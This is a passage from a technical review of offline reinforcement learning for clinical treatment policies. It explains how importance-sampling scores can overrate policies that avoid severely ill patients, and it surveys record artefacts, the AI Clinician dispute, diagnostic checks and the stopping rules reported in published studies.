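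Longer courses of treatment make this easier, even with few treatments to choose from. In another of their examples, one initial choice leads to success half the time and otherwise to a series of further decisions that all end badly, like an operation that leads to repeated surgery. With two options at each of 17 further decisions, there are 131,072 possible sequences, more than the number of patients in most clinical cohorts. The policy can pick a sequence that no patient received, so that every bad outcome has zero weight and only the successes count toward the score.

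#### Why a validation set does not expose it

Splitting the patients helps against sampling noise because luck in one group does not carry over to another. But if a policy avoids the usual treatments for severely ill patients, those patients also get little weight in the validation set, because they received the usual treatments there too.

In the example with 200 severely ill patients, suppose doctors give the new combination to one such patient in a thousand. The chance that nobody in another group of 200 received it is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. In that case the policy would score well on the new patients for the same wrong reason, so a final test set of the same size would probably not expose the error.

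Liu and colleagues consider several other defences insufficient. Adding a constant to all rewards does not help, because it shifts every WIS estimate equally. A penalty on the variance of the score may miss a policy that avoids only a small group of patients, since avoiding so few barely changes the variance. Requiring each treatment to have a minimum probability under the behaviour policy relies on a model of what doctors do, and that model may give a treatment a reasonable probability in a state where no similar patient received it.

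### Restricting the policy to eligible actions

Their own remedy requires an actual recorded example. At step *h*, a treatment is *eligible* for a patient in state *x* only if a patient in a similar state received it at the same step:

$$A_h(x)=\{a:\ \text{some record }(x_h,a)\text{ has }\operatorname{dist}(x,x_h)\le\delta\}$$

The distance compares the patients' measurements, and δ sets how similar those measurements must be. After each update, the algorithm, POELA, removes ineligible treatments and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It maximises a WIS score with capped weights, minus an optional penalty for variance.

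In the example above, the new combination would be ineligible for the severely ill, so the policy would have to choose among treatments that such patients received, and their outcomes would then count. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for single steps. If the policy's probabilities change by at most *L* per unit of distance, the weights of the records near any recorded patient sum to at least 1 − δ*L*|*A*|, where |*A*| is the number of treatments. With 25 treatments, this sum is guaranteed to be positive only if δ*L* is below 0.04, which requires the policy to change very little between neighbouring patients.

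#### Results in a tumour simulator

They tested the method in a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours, where the policy decided each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. The state omitted some information that affected the tumour's response. The training and validation sets each had 1,000 simulated patients, and they repeated the experiment five times. A score of 0 corresponds to random treatment and 100 to the best policy found by trial and error in the simulator. The table compares the last policy in training with the checkpoint that scored highest on the validation patients.

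| Method | True value of last policy | True value of selected checkpoint | Selected checkpoint's score minus its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions (POELA) | 95.9 | 92.2 | −1.3 |
| Minimum behaviour-policy probability | 77.0 | 77.0 | 16.1 |
| Variance penalty only | 77.3 | 75.1 | 15.6 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | 13.6 | 57.8 | 37.6 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | 19.6 | 74.8 | 17.7 |

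Selecting a checkpoint gave the two Q-learning methods much better policies than their final ones, but the selected checkpoints' scores were still far too high. It did not help the two methods that optimise the WIS score directly. Limiting the available treatments during training helped more than choosing a better stopping point afterwards.

The advantage depended on the state being incomplete. When Liu and colleagues added the missing information and changed the reward to match, the selected checkpoints had values of 96.9 with pessimistic Q-learning, 94.7 with BCQ and 89.5 with eligible actions.

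#### Results on sepsis records

They also used 14,971 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 60 per cent for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing. Only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation patients could be selected. The results below are WIS estimates for the selected checkpoints on the test patients, since nobody knows the true values.

| Method | Estimated survival | Bootstrap interval | Effective sample size |
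|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 91.5% | 89.6–93.2% | 625 |
| Minimum behaviour-policy probability | 88.0% | 84.8–90.6% | 372 |
| Variance penalty only | 87.7% | 84.9–90.0% | 400 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | 84.4% | 80.1–88.3% | 232 |
| BCQ | 82.7% | 78.3–86.8% | 229 |
| Clinicians | 81.1% | 79.8–82.2% | 2,995 |

Without the minimum effective sample size of 200, pessimistic Q-learning produced the highest score, 96.3 per cent. But its effective sample size was only 1.3, and its interval ran from 57 to 100 per cent. This kind of selection therefore needs the minimum, even though the minimum can't detect a policy that avoids a small group.

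The ranking in the table is less certain than the intervals suggest. POELA optimises the same type of score that the test uses, and both depend on an estimate of how doctors chose treatments. When Liu and colleagues replaced their nearest-neighbour estimate with a neural network, eligible actions scored 85.0 per cent and the variance penalty alone scored 85.5 per cent.

They also report how much weight each policy gave to training patients who died: 2.8 per cent with eligible actions, 0.1 per cent with the minimum probability and 0.3 per cent with the variance penalty alone. They interpret the higher figure as a sign that the policy with eligible actions avoids these patients less. But with rewards of 100 for survival and 0 for death, this weight is the policy's estimated mortality on the training patients. A low figure could therefore mean either that the policy avoids dying patients or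 that it would save them, a difficulty they partly acknowledge. More direct evidence comes from test patients with severe organ failure, for whom the policy with eligible actions chose treatments closer to the clinicians' than the other methods did.

The similarity limit δ itself needs tuning, and loosening it mostly improved the score on the training patients. As δ rose from 0.4 to 1.0, their estimated survival rose from 91.6 to 99.1 per cent. On the test patients, it rose from 86.6 to 91.5 per cent at δ = 0.8, then fell to 90.2, while the effective sample size fell from 1,278 to 543.

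### Testing the selected policy

A test set protects against this overfitting only if its results never influence the choice of when to stop training. If researchers see a poor test result and then train for longer, they are using the test patients as validation patients. The data must also be split by patient. If steps from one stay fall on both sides of the split, a flexible model can match a patient's record to one from four hours earlier and reproduce the outcome from its training data. Splitting one person's repeat admissions creates a similar problem.

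Even an untouched test set can miss avoidance, so researchers need a separate check on which patients contribute to the score. Swaminathan and Joachims note that importance weights should average 1 over all records, and Liu and colleagues add that they should also average 1 among patients who start in the same state. Researchers could group test patients by severity at admission and compute the average weight in each group before WIS rescales the weights. In the example of 1,000 patients, the average is 1 among the moderately ill and 0 among the severely ill, which shows that the severely ill do not contribute to the score. With long stays the averages are noisy, so a moderate departure from 1 is only weak evidence of avoidance.

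Scoring a policy known to be bad is another useful check. Gottesman and colleagues found that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform all the others under one form of weighted importance sampling. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) also shows both the AI Clinician and a policy without drugs looking better than the doctors. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) left out statistical off-policy evaluation, partly because withholding treatment from critical patients could earn a misleadingly high score.

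In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that WIS evaluates the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that this does not affect the AI Clinician, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. That distinguishes it from the no-drug policy, but WIS can also give the sickest patients little or no weight when a policy recommends higher doses than they received. Reporting the average weight at each level of severity would address the question more directly.

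Later methods try to make a policy easier to evaluate while it is being trained. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) balances a policy's expected score against the expected strength of the statistical evidence that it beats current practice. This favours smaller changes that a test set can confirm. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) instead adds information about treatments that patients did not receive. In a sepsis simulator, with ideal information, 1,000 patient records had an effective sample size of 994. In a hospital, people would have to judge what would have happened, and their errors could bias the estimate however large the effective sample size.

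## Artefacts of clinical records that held-out data do not reveal

Testing on held-out patients can often reveal an error caused by choosing among noisy scores. It is much less useful for errors caused by how hospitals treat patients and keep records, because the same habits shaped the training, validation and test data. An *artefact* is a pattern in the records that reflects those habits rather than the effect of treatment.

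### A wrong target

A learning algorithm estimates the average outcome of the patients who received a treatment. A doctor needs to know the average outcome if all similar patients received it. For treatment *a* in state *s*, the gap between the two is

$$b(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[Y^{a}\mid s]$$

*Y* is the recorded outcome, and *Y*ᵃ is the outcome a patient would have if given treatment *a*. The gap is zero if doctors in effect choose treatments at random among patients who look the same in the records.

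Splitting the data does not reveal this gap, because *b* is the same in every group of patients. In the earlier example of a drug for low blood pressure, which doctors gave mainly to severely ill patients, the recorded value was 0.525 with the drug and 0.733 without it. The true values are 0.725 if everyone receives the drug and 0.52 if nobody does. The records therefore make the drug look about 0.21 worse than no drug, although it is better by about the same amount.

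Stopping earlier doesn't help either. In that example, the Q-value was already higher without the drug (0.37) than with it (0.26) at the first check, so the policy from every trained checkpoint withholds the drug. Early stopping works when a network learns real patterns before false ones, and networks often do learn real patterns before they fit noise. But fitting a bias lowers the training loss just as much as fitting a treatment effect of the same size, so there is no general reason to expect the network to learn the effect first.

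A model can even reproduce a hospital's overall results and still be wrong about other policies. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million courses of illness from their sepsis model under the clinicians' own policy. The model predicted 22.47 per cent mortality and an average stay of 14.51 steps, against 22.5 per cent and 14.42 steps in the data. This is a good check that grouping patients into 750 states did not distort the overall results, but a confounded model would pass it too. In the drug example, a model that assigns 76 per cent survival to patients on the drug and 87 per cent to the others correctly predicts 82.5 per cent survival under the doctors' policy.

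### Sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors treat sicker patients more intensively, and sicker patients have worse outcomes, so treatments can look more harmful than they are. This bias is called *confounding by indication*. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) describes a likely case in a South Korean stroke registry. Among patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), those who received anticoagulants had more severe strokes on average (6.8 against 4.2 on a standard severity score). Even after statistical adjustment, recurrent strokes of any kind were one percentage point more common in the treated group. Rhee warns against reading this as harm from the drugs.

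The main part of the study tested whether the same kind of bias could make a learned policy look better than physicians. It covered 44,894 patients with ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) at 20 hospitals after a 2018 change in guidelines. The policy chose among six combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once early in the stay and once at discharge. The outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward subtracts one sixth for each point on this scale and a further 0.3 for death, and adds 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1.

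Rhee tried five families of algorithm and designed 14 rewards, but did not test every combination. Rhee compared the algorithms using a single reward in an earlier, larger cohort. The five were conservative Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, plain imitation of physicians, and a decision transformer, which treats choosing a treatment as predicting the next item in a sequence. None showed an improvement over physicians, and implicit Q-learning did worse than them. The experiments on the 44,894 patients then used only conservative Q-learning.

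#### Removing prognosis from the reward

With the standard reward, FQE estimated a gain of 0.0069 over physicians (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty of 0.2 for patients who got markedly worse within 72 hours raised the estimate to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Many readers would take the second result as strong evidence for the policy.

Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability score from 743 features that excluded treatment. The new reward was the predicted score minus the actual score, divided by six. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ended at 3 earned +1/6, and one with a predicted score of 0 who ended at 1 earned −1/6. A reward based only on the actual score would have been lower for the first patient (−3/6 against −1/6), even though that patient did better than predicted.

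Adjusting for each patient's prognosis before treatment is a useful test of whether a policy's apparent advantage is real. Treatment cannot change that prognosis, so the adjustment shifts the true value of every policy by the same amount, and a real advantage should remain. If the advantage disappears, it probably came from differences between patients.

To separate the two parts of the reward, Rhee used a two-by-two design that varied whether the final outcome was adjusted for prognosis and how the reward treated early worsening. The table shows the estimated gain over physicians for each reward with a published result.

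| Final outcome | No penalty for early worsening | Unadjusted penalty | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | +0.0069 | +0.0101 | – |
| Adjusted for prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

Adjusting the final outcome lowered the estimate by 0.0036 without the penalty for early worsening and by 0.0166 with it. The average reduction, 0.0101, is Rhee's reported main effect (p = 0.001). The difference between the reductions, 0.0130, is the interaction (p = 0.004), which suggests that the penalty increased the confounding in the final outcome. Rhee describes the second factor as an unadjusted or an adjusted penalty, but the reported effects match the first two columns, which compare no penalty with an unadjusted one.

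Adjusting both parts lowered the estimate from +0.0101 to +0.0025 (p = 0.291). Rhee states that adjusting the final outcome accounted for 218.6 per cent of this fall. The figure exceeds 100 per cent because that step alone lowered the estimate to −0.0065, and adjusting the penalty then raised it.

In the three-month comparison, the adjusted reward also left out the extra terms for death and good recovery, so the adjustment may not explain the whole difference. A second comparison, among 35,744 patients with disability scores after one year, avoids this problem. The estimated gain was +0.0133 (p = 0.001) when the reward subtracted the average outcome of the whole group, and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) when it subtracted each patient's predicted outcome.

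All these gains are small. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so even +0.0101 is only 6 per cent of a point. The study matters because cross-validation did not prevent a p-value of 0.0002.

A standard sensitivity check, the *E-value*, also failed to detect the bias. It measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result. For the gain of +0.0101 it was 18.4, which looks reassuring, yet adjusting for prognosis removed most of the gain. According to Rhee, the check missed this because the E-value concerns factors outside the data, while this bias came in through the reward. The 18.4 is also doubtful because Rhee calculated it from the estimate divided by its standard error, so more data would raise it even if the gain stayed the same. It ranges from 18 to 302, depending on how many of the 15 repeated estimates one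 treats as independent.

#### Limits of the stroke study

The problem was nearly one-step, because 414 of the 421 features in the state barely changed between the two decisions. Six of the other seven recorded treatments, and the last was a severity score that was missing for about 80 per cent of patients. The study therefore provides little evidence about how confounding builds up over a long course of treatment, such as the eighteen steps in the sepsis example.

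The adjustment may also have removed part of a real benefit. If sicker patients reliably get a better drug, a model that predicts outcomes from severity will count some of the drug's effect as an effect of severity. Rhee estimates that at most 27 per cent of a true effect could disappear this way. Correcting for a loss that large would raise +0.0033 to about +0.0045, still under 3 per cent of a point on the disability scale.

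All the patients came from one registry of large referral hospitals that followed guidelines closely, so a policy had little room to improve on the care they gave. Rhee used 100,000 updates for every policy and 50,000 for every evaluation. The results show that the artefact was present after that much training, but not whether shorter training would have reduced it.

### Care withdrawn near death

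When a patient in intensive care is dying, doctors and family may agree to stop life-sustaining treatment. Many databases don't record the decision. They show only a very sick patient whose vasopressor dose falls and who dies soon afterwards.

Unrecorded decisions to stop treatment can push a learned policy towards too much treatment. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2022) compared learned policies for sepsis with what clinicians did in the hours before a patient's death. The policies recommended vasopressors more and more often as death approached. Clinicians gave them about 40 per cent of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. One explanation is that the reward depended on survival, while decisions to stop treatment were common but missing from the data. Patients who received no vasopressor in their last hours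 nearly all died, which could make withholding the drug look deadlier than it is.

The same pattern appeared in validation patients, so the paper concludes that overfitting did not cause it. The pattern also persisted with a different learning algorithm and when several networks had to agree before recommending the drug.

An algorithm that imitates clinicians can make the opposite mistake and learn to reduce treatment for the sickest patients. Ren and Liao call this *toxic mimicry* in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026). They trained two models on data from sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. One was a decision transformer that learned to predict the clinicians' next dose from the patient's measurements, earlier doses and outcome. The other did not take earlier doses as input. It combined imitation with conservative Q-learning and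 gave extra weight to unusual treatment decisions.

The decision transformer scored better on both standard measures. Its squared error in predicting doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for the other model, and its FQE score was 65.3, against 63.4. Ren and Liao then set every test patient's lactate level to each of 15 values, leaving everything else unchanged. Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, and guidelines use it as a criterion for more intensive treatment. As lactate rose, the decision transformer reduced treatment by about 15 per cent, then partly reversed the reduction at extreme levels, while the other model increased treatment by about 10 per cent.

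The checkpoint with the lowest validation error was kept for each model. For an imitation model, this is the checkpoint that most closely copies what clinicians did, including any withdrawal of care.

The result is a good reason to test how policies respond to severity, but the evidence that withdrawn care caused the problem is indirect. The data had no labels for comfort care, so Ren and Liao could not check whether the pattern disappears without those patients. Changing lactate while leaving blood pressure and earlier doses fixed may also create patients unlike any in the records, and a model can behave oddly on such patients for reasons unrelated to withdrawn care. A hospital that records comfort-care orders could run a more direct test by removing all steps after such an order and retraining.

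### Time steps that blur cause and effect

Averaging the measurements within each time step can make a treatment's effect appear to come before the treatment. In an example from *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019), a patient's blood pressure drops sharply, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one four-hour time step. The average for that step may look normal, so the record appears to show a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient who didn't need it.

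One remedy is to pair each treatment with the measurements from the previous time step, so that the state contains nothing measured after treatment began. But if the measurement that prompted a treatment falls into the same step as the treatment, it then appears to come afterwards. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examines this problem in 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. In over 70 per cent of the cases in which a high or low glucose reading led to a change in the insulin rate, the reading and the change fell into the same time step, so their order was reversed in the processed data.

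Even short time steps have this problem, because doctors react quickly. The median delay between a high glucose reading and an increase in insulin was 14 minutes. If steps begin at arbitrary times, two events 14 minutes apart fall into the same one-hour step 77 per cent of the time and the same four-hour step 94 per cent of the time.

Frost and colleagues then measured the damage in a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients, where they could run the finished policies. A competent but imperfect controller generated the data, making decisions at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. They trained policies by imitation, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning on the original data and processed versions of it, with 50 runs for each combination.

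On the original data, both Q-learning methods clearly improved on the controller. When trained on data averaged into four-hour steps, all three methods did worse than the controller, and up to 60 per cent worse than with the original data. Yet fitted Q evaluation on the averaged data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The starting states for these estimates came from virtual patients kept out of training, but those patients' records had been averaged in the same way.

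In this experiment, Frost and colleagues stopped training early based on performance in a separate group of virtual patients, but the policies trained on four-hour steps were still worse than the controller.

The damage probably had causes other than reversed order. A policy trained on regular steps also learns to expect decisions at regular times, but in real care the timing varies. Frost and colleagues tested another version of the data without averaging, in which they treated each long decision as a series of ten-minute ones. Policies trained on this version also did worse than those trained on the original data, but FQE predicted their performance fairly well. Averaging therefore seems to have caused most of FQE's overestimation. The effect may be larger or smaller in hospitals, because the simulated intervals were random, whereas doctors check unstable patients more often.

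Most published work could have this problem, since 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed converted their data to regular time steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in sepsis records, using the same training procedure. To score a policy on data with a different step length, they converted its doses to match. One-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results when the estimate of the behaviour policy stayed fixed, but the pattern changed with a different training setup. These scores came from off-policy evaluation on the same kind of records, so they can't show which step length would be best for patients.

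### Information from later in the stay

Clinical records have gaps, and the way researchers fill them can leak information from the future. Suppose a patient's lactate is 2 at 8 a.m. and 6 at 4 p.m. A straight line between the two readings gives a value of 4 at noon, although nobody could have known then that lactate was rising. A policy trained on the filled-in data can seem to react early to deterioration, and it will seem just as good on held-out patients whose gaps were filled in the same way. In live use, however, the policy will not have the 4 p.m. reading at noon.

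Filling missing readings with the patient's average over the whole stay leaks future information into earlier time steps, because that average includes later readings. Carrying the last reading forward avoids this leak but uses outdated values.

Leaks can also enter through the choice of variables. Rhee removed disability and stroke severity at discharge, length of stay and discharge destination from the state, because doctors could not have known them when choosing treatment. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which reused the sepsis data of Komorowski and colleagues, dropped a variable for fluid intake over the current four hours because it was part of the treatment the policy had to choose. The evidence on leaks is less direct than the evidence on time steps, since neither study reports how much these variables would have raised the scores.

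### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Several of these artefacts came up in an early dispute about the sepsis policy of Komorowski and colleagues. Jeter and colleagues were troubled that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians, and tried to reproduce the work. They used one-hour time steps and 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors.

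Mortality in this group was 40 per cent, equivalent to a value of about 20 on a scale from −100 to 100. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, or 30 per cent mortality. Jeter and colleagues then looked at one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a fifteen-hour period, throughout which the policy recommended no treatment. They attributed this to the way the data represented patients and to an evaluation that gave little weight to difficult cases, a problem known as propensity overfitting. They also argued that a reward based only on 90-day survival kept the policy from learning the immediate link between vasopressors and blood pressure.

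In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model on a different group of patients, which left out the important decision of whether to start treatment. They rejected conclusions from a single patient as "proof-by-example". They defended the survival reward by citing trials in which treatments improved short-term measurements but worsened survival. They conceded that a four-hour time step is "quite coarse".

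The reply is right that the example is not reliable evidence about the AI Clinician itself. It also notes that the patient's own doctors tolerated a very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little change in vasopressor dose. It suggests that external factors explain this and that the patient perhaps did not belong in the training data. A decision to limit treatment could be one such factor. If so, the case shows how clinical records can distort any policy trained on them.

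The reply also qualifies the finding that patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations had the lowest mortality, which had seemed to support the system. That analysis averaged the differences over each stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. Confounding could also contribute, because the patients who need unusual doses are often the sickest.

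### Tests that can reveal an artefact

#### Policies that should score badly

A policy known to be bad should score worse than experienced clinicians. Luo and colleagues included simple policies of this kind, such as treating at random or giving no drugs, in more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They also included a supervised model that predicts the clinicians' choices, to see whether reinforcement learning added anything.

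The table shows some of their results on test patients. The reward is based on a standard early-warning score and on death in hospital, and higher (less negative) values are better. The clinicians' observed average was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
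| Supervised imitation | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random treatment scored higher than the clinicians and three of the four learned policies. The doubly robust method gave the second-best score in the table to a policy of giving everyone the maximum doses. It also scored every policy, including giving no drugs, far above the clinicians' actual average, so its scores are not believable as predictions.

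The deep Q-network scored highest in both columns, but its lead over random treatment under weighted importance sampling was only 0.05. A comparison without the simple policies would have made it look like a clear winner. The identical scores for batch-constrained Q-learning and no drugs are also suspicious. This could happen if the same few patients had nearly all the weight in both estimates.

Passing this test is only weak reassurance, because a harmful policy can also pass it. In the drug example, the harmful policy of withholding the drug from everyone scores 0.73, while random treatment scores about 0.63.

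#### Outcomes that treatment cannot change

A *negative control* replaces the outcome with something that treatment cannot have affected, such as a measurement taken before treatment began. If a policy still appears to improve it, the apparent improvement is an artefact.

In the drug example, 75 per cent of treated patients were severely ill beforehand, compared with 8 per cent of untreated patients. Suppose the researchers later find a severity score recorded before treatment and use it as the outcome. The evaluation would then estimate that withholding the drug from everyone reduces the share of severely ill patients from 35 to 8 per cent, which is impossible because the drug cannot change a score recorded before it was given. The measurement used as the outcome must not be part of the state. Otherwise, the model could predict it perfectly whatever the treatment and would find no effect.

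Rhee ran a related check with artificial outcomes in which statins had no effect. The procedure still estimated that statins changed disability by −0.026 points (p = 0.04). Rhee calls this bias conservative, but lower disability is better, so it looks like a small false benefit. On the scale of the policy values, it is about 0.004, which is larger than the adjusted gain of +0.0025. However, it concerns statins alone, not the whole policy.

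Ren and Liao ran a similar test, adding random noise to each patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and measuring how much the recommended doses changed. The decision transformer's doses changed about twice as much as the other model's. Creatinine is an imperfect choice for this test because kidney function can be a legitimate reason to change a patient's fluids.

#### Clinicians' review of disagreements

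When the policy and the treating clinicians disagree, doctors can check the written notes for reasons missing from the database. A note about comfort care or a planned operation may explain why a patient did not get the drug the policy recommended. The doctors need a random sample of disagreements, because a hand-picked case is open to the objection that Komorowski and colleagues raised.

It also helps to see where disagreements cluster. In the stroke study, 57 per cent of disagreements involved statins, and a history of atrial fibrillation was the patient characteristic most strongly linked to disagreement. In the cardiovascular-modelling study of sepsis, the gap between policy and clinicians widened in the last hours of life, which suggests that care was being withdrawn. Reviewers can recognise an implausible recommendation, but they may also reject a good one because it is unfamiliar,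 so it is best to check their objections against the data.

#### A six-step checklist

Rhee combines several tests into a checklist for studies that report an improvement over clinicians:

1. Confirm the gain with FQE. If the learning algorithm's own Q-values give a gain at least twice as large, do not rely on them alone.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10 per cent of the patients before using importance sampling. In the stroke study it was 0.21 per cent, or about 94 patients.
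3. Calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the gain.
4. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain remains.
5. Compare the result with methods that estimate treatment effects without reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether differences between subgroups are stable, and treat them as ideas for trials.

The sixth step revealed another artefact in the stroke data. Hospitals whose physicians disagreed more with the policy had larger estimated gains from it. The correlation between agreement and estimated gain was −0.495 before the reward was adjusted and −0.026 after.

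The fifth step supported the main finding. Comparing predicted outcomes with and without statins gave an estimated benefit of 0.0355 before adjustment and 0.0088 after. A small effect remained, whereas the learned policy had shown no clear gain.

Rhee applied the checklist to three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician, and found that none had reported FQE. The checklist is based on experience with one registry, and nobody has yet shown that studies that pass it do better in practice. It also has no step for training length.

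### Does longer training make artefacts worse?

There is very little direct evidence on whether artefacts grow with further training. Rhee never varied the training length. Ren and Liao trained for up to 15 epochs but reported their tests only for the checkpoint with the lowest validation error. Frost and colleagues used early stopping in every run on the diabetes simulator and did not compare these with longer runs. These studies show only that artefacts can survive a sensible stopping rule.

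Either result is plausible. Severity and treatment are linked in most of the data, so a network could learn the link early and gain nothing more from it later. Withdrawal of care affects only a minority of patients, in their last hours, so a network might need longer to learn its effect. In fitted Q iteration, a biased value at the end of a stay also takes one iteration per step to reach earlier decisions. But information about real treatment effects moves back at the same rate, so stopping sooner would keep both from reaching the earliest decisions.

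Researchers could determine whether longer training makes a policy rely more on an artefact in a particular data set by running the tests on saved checkpoints. In the stroke study, for example, they could score each checkpoint with both the original and the prognosis-adjusted reward. If the original score kept rising while the adjusted score stayed flat or fell, the policy would be relying more on the artefact as training continued.

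## Stopping rules in clinical studies and tests on new patients

Clinical studies rarely explain why training ended when it did. Zheng and colleagues are an exception. They stopped training their oxygen policy once its agreement with physicians had not improved for 500 iterations. Other articles tend to give a round number of epochs or no number.

### What eight studies report

Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, trained a policy to choose steroid doses for patients with sepsis. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, trained one to choose a ventilator's pressure, oxygen level and breath size.

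Another intensive-care decision is when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for this decision in the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They used fitted Q iteration, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a clinician's review of the study.

Two more studies also address fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha, 2026) trained a deep Q-network with a penalty for departing from clinicians' choices. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) combined a learned policy with two models that predict what clinicians would do.

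The table compares these five studies with the diuretic study of Lee and colleagues, Gao's sepsis study and Rhee's stroke study.

| Study | Patients | Algorithm | Training length or stopping rule for the policy | Signals monitored or used for selection | Patients for the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bologheanu and colleagues | 3,051 admissions, one hospital | Actor-critic | No rule given; a plot marks the end of training | Error, agreement, lower bound on estimated value | 305 admissions held out |
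| Liu, Xu and colleagues | 21,595 patients, many US hospitals | Batch-constrained Q-learning | "Several" iterations | Not stated | 5,105 patients from another database |
| Lee and colleagues | 36,570 stays, one hospital | Value iteration with two constraints | None given | Weighted importance sampling (WIS), effective sample size | 6,805 later stays held out |
| Kalimouttou and colleagues | 3,608 patients, five hospitals | Fitted Q iteration | "Optimal number" of iterations; method in a supplement | Left to the supplement | 628 from the same hospitals, 10,217 from others |
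| Purwanti and colleagues | 18,830 patients, one hospital | Deep Q-network with a penalty | 100 epochs | Loss and Q-values | A tenth of the patients held out |
| Kumar, Saran and colleagues | 27,799 stays, two databases | Advantage-weighted regression | None given | Agreement, average reward | Not stated for the policy |
| Gao | Sepsis patients | Batch-constrained Q-learning | 200,000 epochs | WIS | None; scores come from validation patients |
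| Rhee | 44,894 patients, 20 hospitals | Conservative Q-learning | 100,000 updates | Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) | None; cross-validation |

None of the eight main articles states the condition that ended policy training. This omission matters little for Lee and colleagues, who stored their values in a table of 60 states, where value iteration converges. It matters more for OVISS because each step lasted one hour and records ran for up to 120 hours, so a death at the end may need 120 iterations to influence the first decision.

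Even when a study reports its number of epochs, readers need the size of the data set to judge how much training that was. If an epoch is one pass through the training data, the 100 epochs used by Purwanti and colleagues amount to about 29 million patient steps, while the 250 epochs in the steroid study amount to about 5 million because its data set is much smaller.

A held-out test set doesn't guarantee a believable score either. On their test patients, Purwanti and colleagues estimated values of 9.18 for the policy and 8.60 for the clinicians using WIS, and 18.42 and 17.76 using FQE. The policy scored higher with both methods, but the two estimates for the clinicians differ by more than nine points, about fourteen times the larger of the policy's two estimated gains. The final reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, and 73.6 per cent of patients survived, so final rewards averaged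 about 7.1 before discounting. The FQE estimate for the clinicians would be right only if the smaller rewards for improving organ function and lactate added more than ten points per patient.

Kumar, Saran and colleagues report that their combined system matched the recorded treatment 83 per cent of the time. Two of its three parts were trained to predict that treatment and could override the learned policy, so high agreement is unsurprising and does not measure patient outcomes. On its own, the learned policy agreed 80 per cent of the time, but only 5 per cent of its fluids-only recommendations matched what the patient received. Such differences in scoring make studies hard to compare, and Luo and colleagues count the lack of a standard evaluation metric among the field's main problems.

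### Steroids for sepsis: three signals during training

Bologheanu and colleagues plotted how their policy changed during training. Each day, the policy chose either no steroid or one of four dose ranges. They used 70 per cent of admissions for training, 20 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing.

At the start, the policy chose all five options equally often and agreed with the doctors on 22 per cent of days. By epoch 50 it clearly preferred to withhold steroids. After epoch 200, the 95 per cent lower bound on its estimated value was above the doctors' average. The training error levelled off after 250 epochs, at 4.4 per cent of its initial size. By then the policy agreed with the doctors on 63 per cent of days and withheld steroids on 65 per cent.

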